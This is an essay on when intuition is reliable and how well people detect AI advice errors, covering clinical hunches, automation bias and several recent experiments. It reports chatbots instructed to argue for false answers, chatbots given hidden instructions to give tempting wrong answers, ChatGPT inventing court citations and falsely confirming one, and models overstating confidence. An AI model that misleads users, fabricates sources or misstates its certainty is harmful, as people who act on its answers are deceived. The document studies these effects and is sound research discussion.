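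These studies explain what the nurses noticed, but they can't show how accurate the nurses were. Militello began by asking each nurse for a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease. Militello then asked about wrong hunches and missed cases, but remembered cases don't provide a reliable count of failures. She also found few differences between 14 highly experienced nurses and 5 who had spent about two years in intensive care. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn the skill, though five nurses are too few to be sure.

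Hoops, Fackler and colleagues (2020), in *How good is our diagnostic intuition?*, counted wrong predictions as well as right ones. When staff in a children's intensive care unit ordered a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, the nurses and doctors predicted its result. They made 398 predictions about 135 cultures, 20 of which were positive.

| | Culture was positive | Culture was negative |
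|---|---|---|
| **Clinician predicted positive** | 41 | 107 |
| **Clinician predicted negative** | 9 | 241 |

The clinicians predicted infection in 82% of cases with a positive culture. But when they predicted infection, they were right only 28% of the time, mainly because infection was rare. Their predictions of no infection were right 96% of the time. Overall, they were right 71% of the time. Someone who always predicted no infection would have been right 87% of the time but missed every infection.

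The clinicians' hunches were informative. They predicted infection about 2.7 times as often when there was one as when there wasn't, so a prediction of infection multiplied the odds of infection by 2.7, about as much as one from a source that is right 73% of the time. The nurses caught 9 of the 10 infections they made predictions about, much as one would expect from the 1993 study, but they also predicted infection in 29 of 74 cases where the culture was negative. These judgements weren't purely intuitive, since the clinicians could see laboratory results and had a form listing the signs of infection. They also wrote their predictions on the same form, so they may have influenced one another.

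### Valid cues and practice with feedback

Kahneman and Klein conclude from Simon's account that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. First, the environment must contain valid cues, which are signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the person must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. In a passage quoted in Caulfield's *Two Educational Contexts* (2011), Kahneman asks whether an environment is regular enough to allow predictions and answers "yes for diagnosticians, no for stock pickers". His everyday example of skilled intuition is guessing a spouse's mood from one word on the telephone.

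Chess meets both conditions, because the same patterns recur and a bad move soon leads to trouble. Firefighting probably meets them too. A building is likely to show signs before it collapses, and a commander soon finds out whether he read them correctly. But even the most experienced commander can face a fire he has had no chance to learn about, such as one in a skyscraper that has lost the heat shielding on its supports.

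Valid cues can leave the outcome uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but she recognises good bets more often than a beginner does, so she does better over many games. The amount of practice people need also varies. A child can learn what a dog looks like without seeing thousands of examples, while the usual estimate for becoming a chess master is 10,000 hours. Larrick and Feiler note that some players have become grandmasters in only 3,000. They add that people can build on what others have learnt, so a medical student doesn't have to discover every symptom herself. But she still has to practise recognising symptoms in patients.

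Stock pickers fail the first condition. If public information showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up its price. That leaves very little to learn, so a trader can have decades of practice and daily feedback without learning to beat the market. Some traders will do well for years by luck, and their success will feel to them like skill.

Long-term political forecasting looks similar. In a 2005 study, the American psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated, experienced experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein infer that such events are too complex to predict. They point out that if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have been very different, but nobody can say how.

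The forecasters' failure is harder to explain than the traders'. We have independent reason to think that share prices give traders no useful cues, but the main evidence that political events give experts none is that the experts failed. The experts might also have failed because they learn the outcome years later, when it is hard to tell why a forecast went wrong. Larrick and Feiler mention both explanations. Either way, people have little reason to trust an expert's hunch about politics a decade from now.

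The two conditions also limit what the comparisons between clinicians and statistical formulas can show. Kahneman and Klein point out that most of those studies used tasks with weak cues, where a formula's consistency helps most. They know of none in which people with good experience missed a strong, simple cue that the formula picked up. The studies therefore don't show that a formula would outperform a fire commander.

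### Feedback that misleads

Practice can also make intuition worse. In *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (2015), Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer retell a story from the medical author Lewis Thomas about a physician in early twentieth-century New York. He was famous for recognising typhoid before other doctors could, by feeling patients' tongues. The patients he picked out went on to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself because he didn't wash his hands between patients, and each case he caused made him more confident in his method.

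Hogarth calls an environment *kind* if its feedback is plentiful and accurate, and *wicked* if its feedback is misleading or missing. Feedback can be misleading when people's judgements affect the outcome, as they often do. For example, a manager who has a good feeling about a new employee may give her the best mentor, and then take her success as proof that he can spot talent.

Missing cases can be just as misleading. Suppose that 80% of the applicants for a job would do well in it, and that a manager's hunches about them are worthless. He hires those he has a good feeling about, and 80% of them do well. He concludes that his hunches are right 80% of the time, because he never finds out that 80% of the people he rejected would have done well too. Hiring more people won't help, because he still won't find out how the rejected applicants would have done. The study of blood cultures similarly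 leaves out 131 episodes of possible infection in which nobody ordered a culture.

The woman with the headache has this problem too. She may have had 200 headaches, felt each time that it would pass, and always been right. But if none of the 200 was dangerous, her record doesn't show that she would feel any differently about a bleed in the brain. Someone with no feel for headaches, who always assumed they would pass, would have the same record.

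### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman and Klein hold that skilled intuitions don't feel different from bad ones. Both kinds come to mind quickly and without effort, and usually only one answer appears. People normally can't tell whether that answer came from long experience or from a mental shortcut.

The psychologist Shane Frederick, for example, studied the *bat-and-ball problem*. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Almost everyone first thinks of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. About 50% of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard got this wrong, as did 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

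The problem is designed to mislead, so these rates don't measure how often intuition fails in daily life. But they show that a wrong answer can feel so obvious that intelligent people don't spend a few seconds checking it.

Many bad intuitions come from answering an easier question than the one asked. Most people who are told that a student called Julie read fluently at age four immediately have a sense of what her university grades will be. They pick grades about as impressive as her early reading, although early reading is only a weak guide to grades. The woman may be doing something similar if she judges whether her headache is dangerous by how ill she feels.

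People tend to feel confident when their information fits together, even if it is thin or repetitive. Three friends who heard the same rumour will tell a consistent story, and someone who hears it from each of them may feel surer than she should. Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right only about 70% of the time.

Some experts' confidence does match their accuracy. When weather forecasters gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They make numerical forecasts every day and soon find out whether it rained, so they can learn how much confidence each kind of forecast deserves. Klein also stresses that real experts often notice when a case doesn't fit any pattern they know. So an expert's confidence can be informative if they have had regular practice with prompt feedback. But people can't tell from their confidence whether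 they are experts, because those without the skill often feel just as sure.

### Skilled at one task and not at the next

In 1992, the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed evidence on which professions develop real expertise. Kahneman and Klein give his lists:

| Good performance | Poor performance | Both, depending on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

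The professions in the first column mostly deal with things that stay the same while the expert looks at them, and those in the second mostly have to predict what people will do. In *Competence in experts* (1992), Shanteau uses this difference to explain why two groups of researchers had reached opposite conclusions. Researchers on decision-making had mainly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive psychologists had mainly studied fields such as physics.

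Kahneman and Klein think that professionals are normally skilled at some tasks in their field and not at others, which they call *fractionated expertise*. Auditors may be good at checking money owed to a company and much worse at detecting fraud. Weather forecasters are better at predicting rain than hail. According to Larrick and Feiler, a financial analyst can be expert at valuing a company's shares, but it is extremely difficult to become expert at predicting how their price will change.

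This makes overconfidence more likely, because success at one task can make a person feel qualified for the next. A psychotherapist may soon see whether a remark has upset a patient, but may never learn how the patient was doing ten years later. Outsiders also have trouble telling which of the therapist's judgments to trust, since the therapist has one job title and sounds equally knowledgeable about immediate reactions and long-term outcomes. Kahneman's "yes for diagnosticians" is too generous if it covers every diagnosis a doctor makes. The woman's doctor may have seen hundreds of migraines and very few bleeds, and would have good reason to order a scan instead of relying on intuition.

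### Moral and philosophical intuitions

Some intuitions may never get the feedback that skill requires. A man who feels that it would be wrong to break a promise won't later see a result that shows whether he was right. He may learn that his friend was hurt, which helps him predict how people react but doesn't settle whether it was wrong to hurt the friend.

He does find out whether other people approve, but that trains him to judge what his community accepts. In Lackey's example, villagers learnt from their pastor that women are morally inferior, and they had plenty of approval for believing it. Approval is the correct feedback if right and wrong depend on what a community accepts, but otherwise it could teach him the community's mistakes.

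The accuracy of philosophical intuitions is more mixed. People can check their intuition about the Monty Hall puzzle by playing the game a few hundred times and counting how often switching wins, but they have no similar way to check the intuition that a brain in a vat has justified beliefs.

An intuition that can't be checked may still be true. A defender of moral intuition could say that knowing cruelty is wrong is more like seeing that a step in a proof follows than like recognising a sick baby, so Kahneman and Klein's conditions don't apply. But steps in a proof can be checked in other ways, and the defender still has to explain what makes the moral intuition reliable. Agreement among people with very different upbringings would be some evidence, because they are less likely to make the same mistakes. A strong feeling of certainty would add little, because people can also feel certain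 of the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem.

### Trusting some hunches and not others

The evidence doesn't support trusting one's own intuition equally on every kind of question. The philosophical case for self-trust covers broad faculties, not individual hunches. A person can't tell how reliable a hunch is from how strong it feels. She has to ask whether the situation contains signs that help predict the outcome, and whether she has had the chance to learn them from cases that turned out both ways.

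The advice to slow down and think also suits inexperienced people better than experienced ones. Larrick and Feiler describe an experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Trainees were more accurate if they first read a list of the signs visible in the picture. Family doctors and dermatologists were less accurate with the list, apparently because it interfered with a way of looking that already worked well. Someone without their experience hasn't developed that skill, so they lose little by working through a checklist.

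If the woman often gets migraines, her sense that another one is starting may well be a skilled judgement, since she has had many and soon finds out whether she was right. She has no such experience with a sudden, severe headache of a new kind, so her feeling that it will pass deserves very little weight against the doctor's advice. A feeling that something was seriously wrong would deserve more attention, even if it were no more accurate. The clinicians who suspected an infection were wrong 72% of the time, but they were ordering a test that could show they were wrong. Unnecessary tests have drawbacks, including false alarms and unneeded antibiotics. But if the woman stays at home because she feels that the pain will pass, she misses the examination that could reveal her mistake.

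## Whether people can tell when an AI system is wrong

If the woman with the headache suspects that a chatbot's answer is wrong, her suspicion is itself an intuition. It can be skilled only if wrong answers tend to show recognisable signs and she has had enough feedback to learn them. Whether people should defer to an AI system or weigh its answers depends largely on whether they have enough of this skill, and they need more of it when the system is better.

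### Pilots and automatic aids

In the 1990s, psychologists Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues studied whether people notice when automation is wrong by putting them in simulated flights with automatic aids that sometimes failed. They described what they saw as *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself, even when other evidence contradicts it. People make an *error of omission* when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it, and an *error of commission* when they follow a wrong instruction from the system.

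In a 1999 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges during a simple flight task. Some had an aid that was very reliable but not perfect, and others had no aid. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of the events that it failed to flag, while students with it responded correctly to only 59%. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about two thirds of the time, although the gauges showed that it was wrong.

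In one simulator study, professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, though the other instruments showed no fire. Some later remembered signs of fire that had never appeared.

The students only had to look at a gauge to detect these errors, and those without an aid usually looked. Under both deference and weighing, they should have looked, since even Grundmann's version of preemption makes an exception for evidence that an authority may have missed. But the experiments are a practical problem for the total evidence view, because it depends on people to keep collecting evidence after a machine gives them an answer.

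### Too little weight and too much

Research on advice from other people had found the opposite problem. In experiments by the psychologist Ilan Yaniv, people estimated things such as the date of a historical event, saw someone else's estimate and then gave a final answer. The *weight of advice* is how far people move towards the adviser's estimate, as a share of the distance between the two estimates. Someone who first says 1800, sees 1860 and settles on 1820 gives the advice a weight of one third.

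This is about the usual weight, and it is often too low. If the event happened in 1840, the final answer of 1820 is 20 years out, while an answer halfway between the two estimates would have been 10 years out. Yaniv attributed this to people knowing their own reasons for an estimate but not the adviser's. That would make it hard to weigh the two fairly, which is a reason to defer to a source that is clearly better.

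People's attitudes to statistical formulas and other algorithms seemed inconsistent. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported that people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it do better than a person. They called this *algorithm aversion*. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found *algorithm appreciation*: people moved further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The exception was experienced forecasters, who gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

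The two findings are compatible, because Dietvorst's participants turned against an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, while Logg's mostly hadn't seen any. More recent experiments with a chatbot fit this explanation. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that people tended to rely heavily on an AI adviser at first and relied on it less only after seeing evidence that it was wrong.

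### Whether people notice a bad adviser

In the first of these experiments, 123 students answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each question had two options and the questions were hard, so students got only 49% right. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, a model from early 2025. Jones and colleagues told the model which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. For the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer.

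On the fifth question, the model argued against the student's own answer. Students switched to its answer 95% of the time if its four earlier answers had all been right, 80% if half had been right and 61% if all had been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched anyway, because the fifth question was one the student had been very unsure about. Even so, the model swayed some students after giving four wrong answers in a row.

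Without feedback, people didn't learn to favor the accurate adviser. Across the four experiments, people with feedback followed the consistently accurate adviser 67% of the time and the consistently inaccurate one 21%. People without feedback followed the accurate adviser 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%.

People could tell little from the arguments about whether an answer was true. In the first experiment, the model persuaded students 82% of the time when it defended a false answer and 76% when it defended a true one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Across the experiments, true answers were more persuasive than false ones only when people had been very confident of their own answer. That makes sense, since people need to know something about a subject to see what is wrong with an argument about it.

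Students who had feedback could tell roughly how often the adviser had been wrong, but not why. Those with the worst adviser thought it was about as likely to have made honest mistakes as to have been told to mislead them. This is worrying on the fourth view, which gives so much weight to the maker's conduct, because users can't expect to discover the maker's bad intentions by talking to the product.

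Jones and colleagues chose conditions that favoured the chatbot. Companies don't normally instruct chatbots to talk users out of correct answers, and people usually know more about a subject than these students did. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often ordinary users are misled. They do show that people can't safely judge a source by how convincing each answer is. People need to know the source's track record, whether they plan to defer to it or weigh its answers against other evidence.

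### Doctors and planted errors

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested whether trained professionals are better at noticing an AI system's errors (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They recruited 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. The researchers left the recommendations unchanged for half the doctors and put deliberate errors into three of the six for the other half.

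Other doctors, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the diagnoses, the evidence given and the proposed next steps. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases may have been about twice as large. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, so some of the rest may never have seen the errors.

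Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that wrong information from any source would have had this effect. No group in the trial got the same errors from a colleague or a textbook, so the trial can't rule that out or show that doctors trust AI too much compared with other sources. It also had no group that worked without recommendations, so it doesn't show that the flawed ones left doctors worse off than having none.

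In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues found that people followed the chatbot's advice 83% of the time and a human adviser's 65% of the time. But the human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge, and a senior doctor would probably be harder to resist.

Even if the reply is right, the doctors missed some of the errors they had been trained to look for. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If each planted error changed the main diagnosis, a doctor who copied every recommendation would have been right only about half the time. In that case, the doctors did better by using their own knowledge and other resources than they would have done by deferring. This gives only limited support for weighing a system's advice rather than deferring to it, because few doctors would knowingly use a system that was badly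 wrong in half its cases.

### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

In Shaw and Nave (2026), *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, people solved seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem. Of the 359 people in the first study, 121 worked alone, and the rest could consult the chatbot GPT-4o whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

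People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, which means adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny.

The 79.8% overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answers were the ones people tend to think of by themselves. Shaw and Nave, unlike Schemmer and colleagues, didn't ask people for their own answer before giving the advice, so someone who would have said "10 cents" anyway was counted as following the chatbot.

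The share of puzzles that people solved is better evidence:

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

These figures include people who never opened the chat. Having a wrong chatbot available lowered the share of puzzles people solved by about 14 percentage points, and having a right one raised it by about 25. If the chatbot was right about half the time, people solved about 51% of the puzzles with it, slightly more than they solved alone and about as many as they would have solved by copying every answer.

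People had some ability to detect the errors. They were about 2.8 times as likely to reject a wrong answer (20.2%) as a right one (7.3%). This ability is useful when the chatbot is wrong half the time. But if people rejected answers at the same rates when the chatbot was right 90% of the time, about three quarters of the answers they rejected would be correct, so they would do better to defer.

People who could use the chatbot were also more confident than those who couldn't (77.0% against 65.3%), and their confidence didn't fall reliably when they faced more wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow the chatbot's errors, while those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow them. In a later study, payment and immediate feedback roughly doubled the share of wrong answers that people rejected, but only to 42.3%.

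### Losing the answer "I don't know"

People who can't tell whether an answer is right can still decline to give one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether people do this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026). Their five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people seldom write about online so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always answer incorrectly.

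In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for people who could consult it. In a repeat with recorded answers from the model, the rates were 44% and 3%. The effect was much the same when the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

When people weren't paid for accuracy, those without access to AI got 27.5% of the questions right, and those with access got 9.2%. Some of those with access must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. In the experiment that measured confidence, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

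Money made people only slightly more careful. In one experiment, Marcoccia and colleagues paid people 10 cents for a right answer, took away 10 cents for a wrong one and reminded them of these terms before every question. Even then, people with AI advice declined to answer only 8% of the time, compared with 41% for people without it. The shares of right and wrong answers imply that people with advice lost about 6 cents per question on average and people without it about half a cent, whereas answering "I don't know" every time would have lost them nothing.

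Of these results, this one supports the first view most, since people who relied on their memory of the film did better than people who took the advice. But the questions were chosen because the model failed on them. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually right. The newer models they checked, including GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so a person using one would have had good reason to answer.

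Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the change can't be sensible delegation, because the advice was so bad. But the participants didn't know it was bad. A person whose chatbot has usually been right about films has some reason to trust it again, and a made-up answer about a uniform may not look odd. The participants' mistake may have been to expect the same reliability on an unusual kind of question. They also failed to be more cautious when they couldn't remember the answer themselves, although they then had no way to check what the chatbot told them.

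### Overruling a system that is usually right

In all these experiments except the one with doctors, the researchers either instructed the AI system to mislead people or chose it because it would fail. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) studied a system that was right more often than not. They showed 240 people in Germany and Austria 16 used-car advertisements each and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. All the participants had bought or evaluated a used car, but none were dealers. Three car experts had determined the correct answers.

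Each advertisement came with advice from GPT-5.1. The system was *multi-modal*, meaning that it combined different kinds of information, in this case photographs and a list of the car's specifications. Mishra and colleagues selected the advertisements so that its overall advice was right for exactly 75% of them. Averaged over the four versions of the display, people's decisions divided as follows:

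| | Followed the advice | Overruled the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice was right** | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| **Advice was wrong** | 15.3% | 9.7% |

People made the right decision 63.9% of the time, following right advice in 54.2% of decisions and overruling wrong advice in 9.7%. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had always followed the system. They overruled it in 30.5% of decisions, and it had been right in about two thirds of those.

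They were slightly better than chance at telling wrong advice from right. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, so they were about 1.4 times as likely to reject advice if it was wrong. They needed to be more than three times as likely to reject wrong advice as right advice to gain by overruling a system that is right 75% of the time. At their actual rejection rates, overruling would have helped only if the system had been right less than about 58% of the time.

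This is the clearest result in favour of deference. But the participants got no feedback, so they had little chance to learn how well the system judged prices. Any who wrongly thought they were better at it than the system had no reason to defer. People who knew more about cars also rejected wrong advice somewhat more often, so a few participants may have had good reason to overrule the system even though the average participant did not.

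Mishra and colleagues also tested whether showing people more about how the system reached its advice would help. Some people saw only the overall advice. Others also saw separate advice based only on the photographs and only on the specifications, so they could tell when the two differed. Half of each group got written explanations.

People with all the extra information made the right decision 66.9% of the time, compared with 61.8% for those who saw only the overall advice. They improved because they followed the system more often, and it was usually right. They weren't noticeably better at telling its right advice from its wrong advice.

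Showing people the two verdicts had almost no effect when the verdicts disagreed. When they agreed, showing them made people more likely to follow the overall advice, whether it was right or wrong. The share of right advice that people followed rose from 70.8% to 80.0%, but the share of wrong advice that they overruled fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. The study was designed so that the overall advice was no more likely to be right when the verdicts agreed. Both verdicts also came from the same model, so they shouldn't count as two independent sources.

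As with the flashing lights, people who weighed the evidence well would have made the same choices as people who deferred to the AI system, at least on yes-or-no questions where they knew less than the system and couldn't check its answers.

### How people and AI systems do together

Many organisations want a person to check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. The US health research agency AHRQ points out that this depends on people reviewing effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

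The largest summary of the evidence, by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, so it covers an earlier generation of AI systems. On average, people working with a system did better than people alone, but worse than either the people or the system alone, whichever was better. The pair tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the system at the task, but when the system was better, people tended to make its results worse.

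One would expect this pattern if people need to know a subject to recognise errors in it. It supports weighing the system's answers against one's own judgement for users who know more than the system, and deferring to it for users who know less. Weighing could in theory help most when the user and the system are about equally good but make different mistakes, though only if the user can tell which of them is wrong.

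Doctors can also make too little use of a good system. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 typically scored 76%, and those with only ordinary resources 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The researchers had carefully written the instructions for GPT-4, which a busy doctor might not do, so some of the gap may reflect how the doctors used the chatbot rather than whether they believed it.

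According to the trade magazine Medical Economics, a later essay in the medical journal JAMA cites evidence from medicine and other fields suggesting that where AI is consistently better than people, AI alone also does better than people working with AI. If so, having a doctor approve every answer could harm patients.

This argument depends heavily on the system being consistently better. Performance on written cases doesn't show that a system is better with real patients, who may leave out the fact that matters most. Someone also has to check whether the system is still better after an update or in a different hospital. The evidence therefore supports overruling good systems less often in individual cases, but people still need to test them.

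### Court cases that never happened

The best-known failures outside the laboratory involve errors that anyone could have checked. In 2023, lawyers in New York submitted a legal brief that cited at least six court decisions ChatGPT had made up. The lawyer who did the research had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and the reply was yes. The opposing lawyers looked for the cases and couldn't find them. The judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

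By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 court decisions from several countries about invented citations and other false material produced by AI. Many involved people without a lawyer. The count doesn't show how often such errors happen, because it includes only those a court noticed, and nobody knows how many filings were written with AI.

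A citation invented by a chatbot can look exactly like a real one, with plausible names, a date and a page number, so a lawyer's feeling that it looks right is very weak evidence that it is real. Asking the chatbot again doesn't provide an independent check. But a lawyer can look the case up in a legal database in a minute or two, without any talent for spotting errors.

Deference gets little support here, since a chatbot that invents cases isn't an authority on which cases exist, however well it explains the law. The fourth view fits better. The lawyers could have relied on ChatGPT for a first draft, but they were responsible for what they filed, and the judge fined them. The total evidence view also works well, because a legal database is a much better source on which cases exist than either the chatbot or the lawyer's impression of its answer.

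The woman with the headache can't look up whether she has a bleed in the brain. If the chatbot tells her she can wait, she probably can't tell from its answer whether it is right, and asking it to confirm won't help much. The doctor's advice comes from a different source, and a scan would be better evidence than either.

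## Which signs of reliability can be believed

People who can't tell whether an answer is right may still be able to tell whether its source is good. In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asks how a novice can do this when two supposed experts contradict each other and she doesn't know enough to check their claims. He compares her to a juror who didn't see the crime and hears two eyewitnesses disagree. The juror can still find out whether each witness was there and how well each can see.

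### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

According to Goldman, the novice may have up to five kinds of evidence about the rival experts:

- the arguments they give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what qualified people think of their competence, including their degrees and licences
- their interests and biases
- how often they have been right before

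A novice usually can't check an expert's premises or tell how well they support the conclusion. Goldman thinks she can still learn something from a debate, because an expert who has a reply to every objection probably knows more than one who has none. He trusts speed and polish less, because skilled debaters and coached witnesses have them too. He cites Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's manner is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a good manner. The warning fits chatbots, because developers often train them on which replies people prefer. Winning an argument doesn't show that a chatbot is reliable either, since in Jones and colleagues' experiments the same model was about equally persuasive when told to defend true answers and false ones.

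Agreement is weak evidence if the experts copy one another. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's word, even though each of them is as reliable as he is. Even a follower who agrees only some of the time adds nothing if she is as likely to agree when the guru is wrong as when he is right. Agreement between two AI systems may also be weak evidence if they learnt from much of the same text.

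Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because the experts who award them check that a candidate has mastered what they themselves believe. A credential is therefore worth little if the whole field is unreliable. He mentions a book by Robyn Dawes that casts doubt on the expertise of mental health professionals despite their many credentials. An AI system's nearest equivalent to a credential is a test score. When a medical student passes an exam, her examiners can reasonably assume that she can also do related things they didn't test, because people who can do the tested tasks can usually do the related ones too. They can't assume this about a chatbot, since even the format of a question can change the chatbot's answer, as it did for Gemini in the asthma case.

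An outsider can often discover a source's interests more easily than its competence. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so the gap doesn't prove distortion. But if company-funded studies are almost never unfavourable, a favourable one is weak evidence. The same caution applies to the scores that a developer publishes for its own model.

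### How sure an AI system says it is

A chatbot can also state how likely its answer is to be right. If its confidence is calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error*. They group the chatbot's answers by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight.

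Suppose a system gives 100 answers at 90% confidence, of which 72 are right, and another 100 at 60%, of which 58 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.18 and 0.02. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.18 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.10.

Confidence figures can have a low calibration error without being useful. A system that always says 80% and is right 80% of the time has an error of zero, but its user can't tell which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that systems that are nearly always right can also look better than they are. A system that is right 95% of the time and always says 99% has an error of only 0.04, but it states 99% confidence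 even when it is wrong.

Now suppose another system is right 80% of the time, and states 60% confidence when it is right and 50% when it is wrong. Its calibration error is large, at 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.42, but a user who noticed the pattern could catch every mistake. Researchers therefore also measure whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) does this with AUROC, the chance that a right answer picked at random has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one picked at random, with ties counting as half. The system that always states 80% scores 0.5, no better than chance, while this second system scores a perfect 1.

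In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 15 models, the newest from early 2026. They wrote 200 four-option questions and scored the models with the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses at random and states 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875 on average.

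| | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| One human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 0.117 |
| Random guessing at 25% | 0.1875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing. Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest models, did worst, so a recent release doesn't guarantee good calibration. The volunteer had internet access but only a minute per question, and one person is too few to represent people in general.

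The best scores show that these models' confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time. It scored better than the 0.143 or so it would have got by giving 82.7% confidence on every question, so its varying figures must have carried some information. But a quarter of the questions were practically unknowable by design, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on 1 April 2026. The models tended to give 25% confidence on these, and a user could have guessed without their help that the answers were doubtful. The figures may be less informative on ordinary questions, where users need them more.

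Smaller models can be much worse. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that some of them state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the internal computations of the models it tested contain a well-calibrated signal of their accuracy, but that the confidence they state is almost unrelated to it. A developer might be able to use that signal to correct the stated figures, but users can't see it in what the model writes.

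### How people respond to stated confidence

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People first answered alone. They then saw advice, supposedly from an AI system, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the advice to be right for half of the puzzles, whereas people in an earlier pilot had solved only about 26% by themselves.

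For eight puzzles, the confidence label fitted the advice, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. For seven, the label was misleading, and for five it was medium. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted, but by only 2 points when it was misleading. People who started with the right answer were more likely to switch to a wrong one if it was labelled high confidence, and people who started with a wrong answer usually ignored right advice if it was labelled low confidence.

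The high and low confidence labels were right for 8 of 15 puzzles, barely better than a coin toss, but people relied on them anyway. They also rated high-confidence advice as more useful than low-confidence advice, 2.48 against 1.87 on a scale from 1 to 4.

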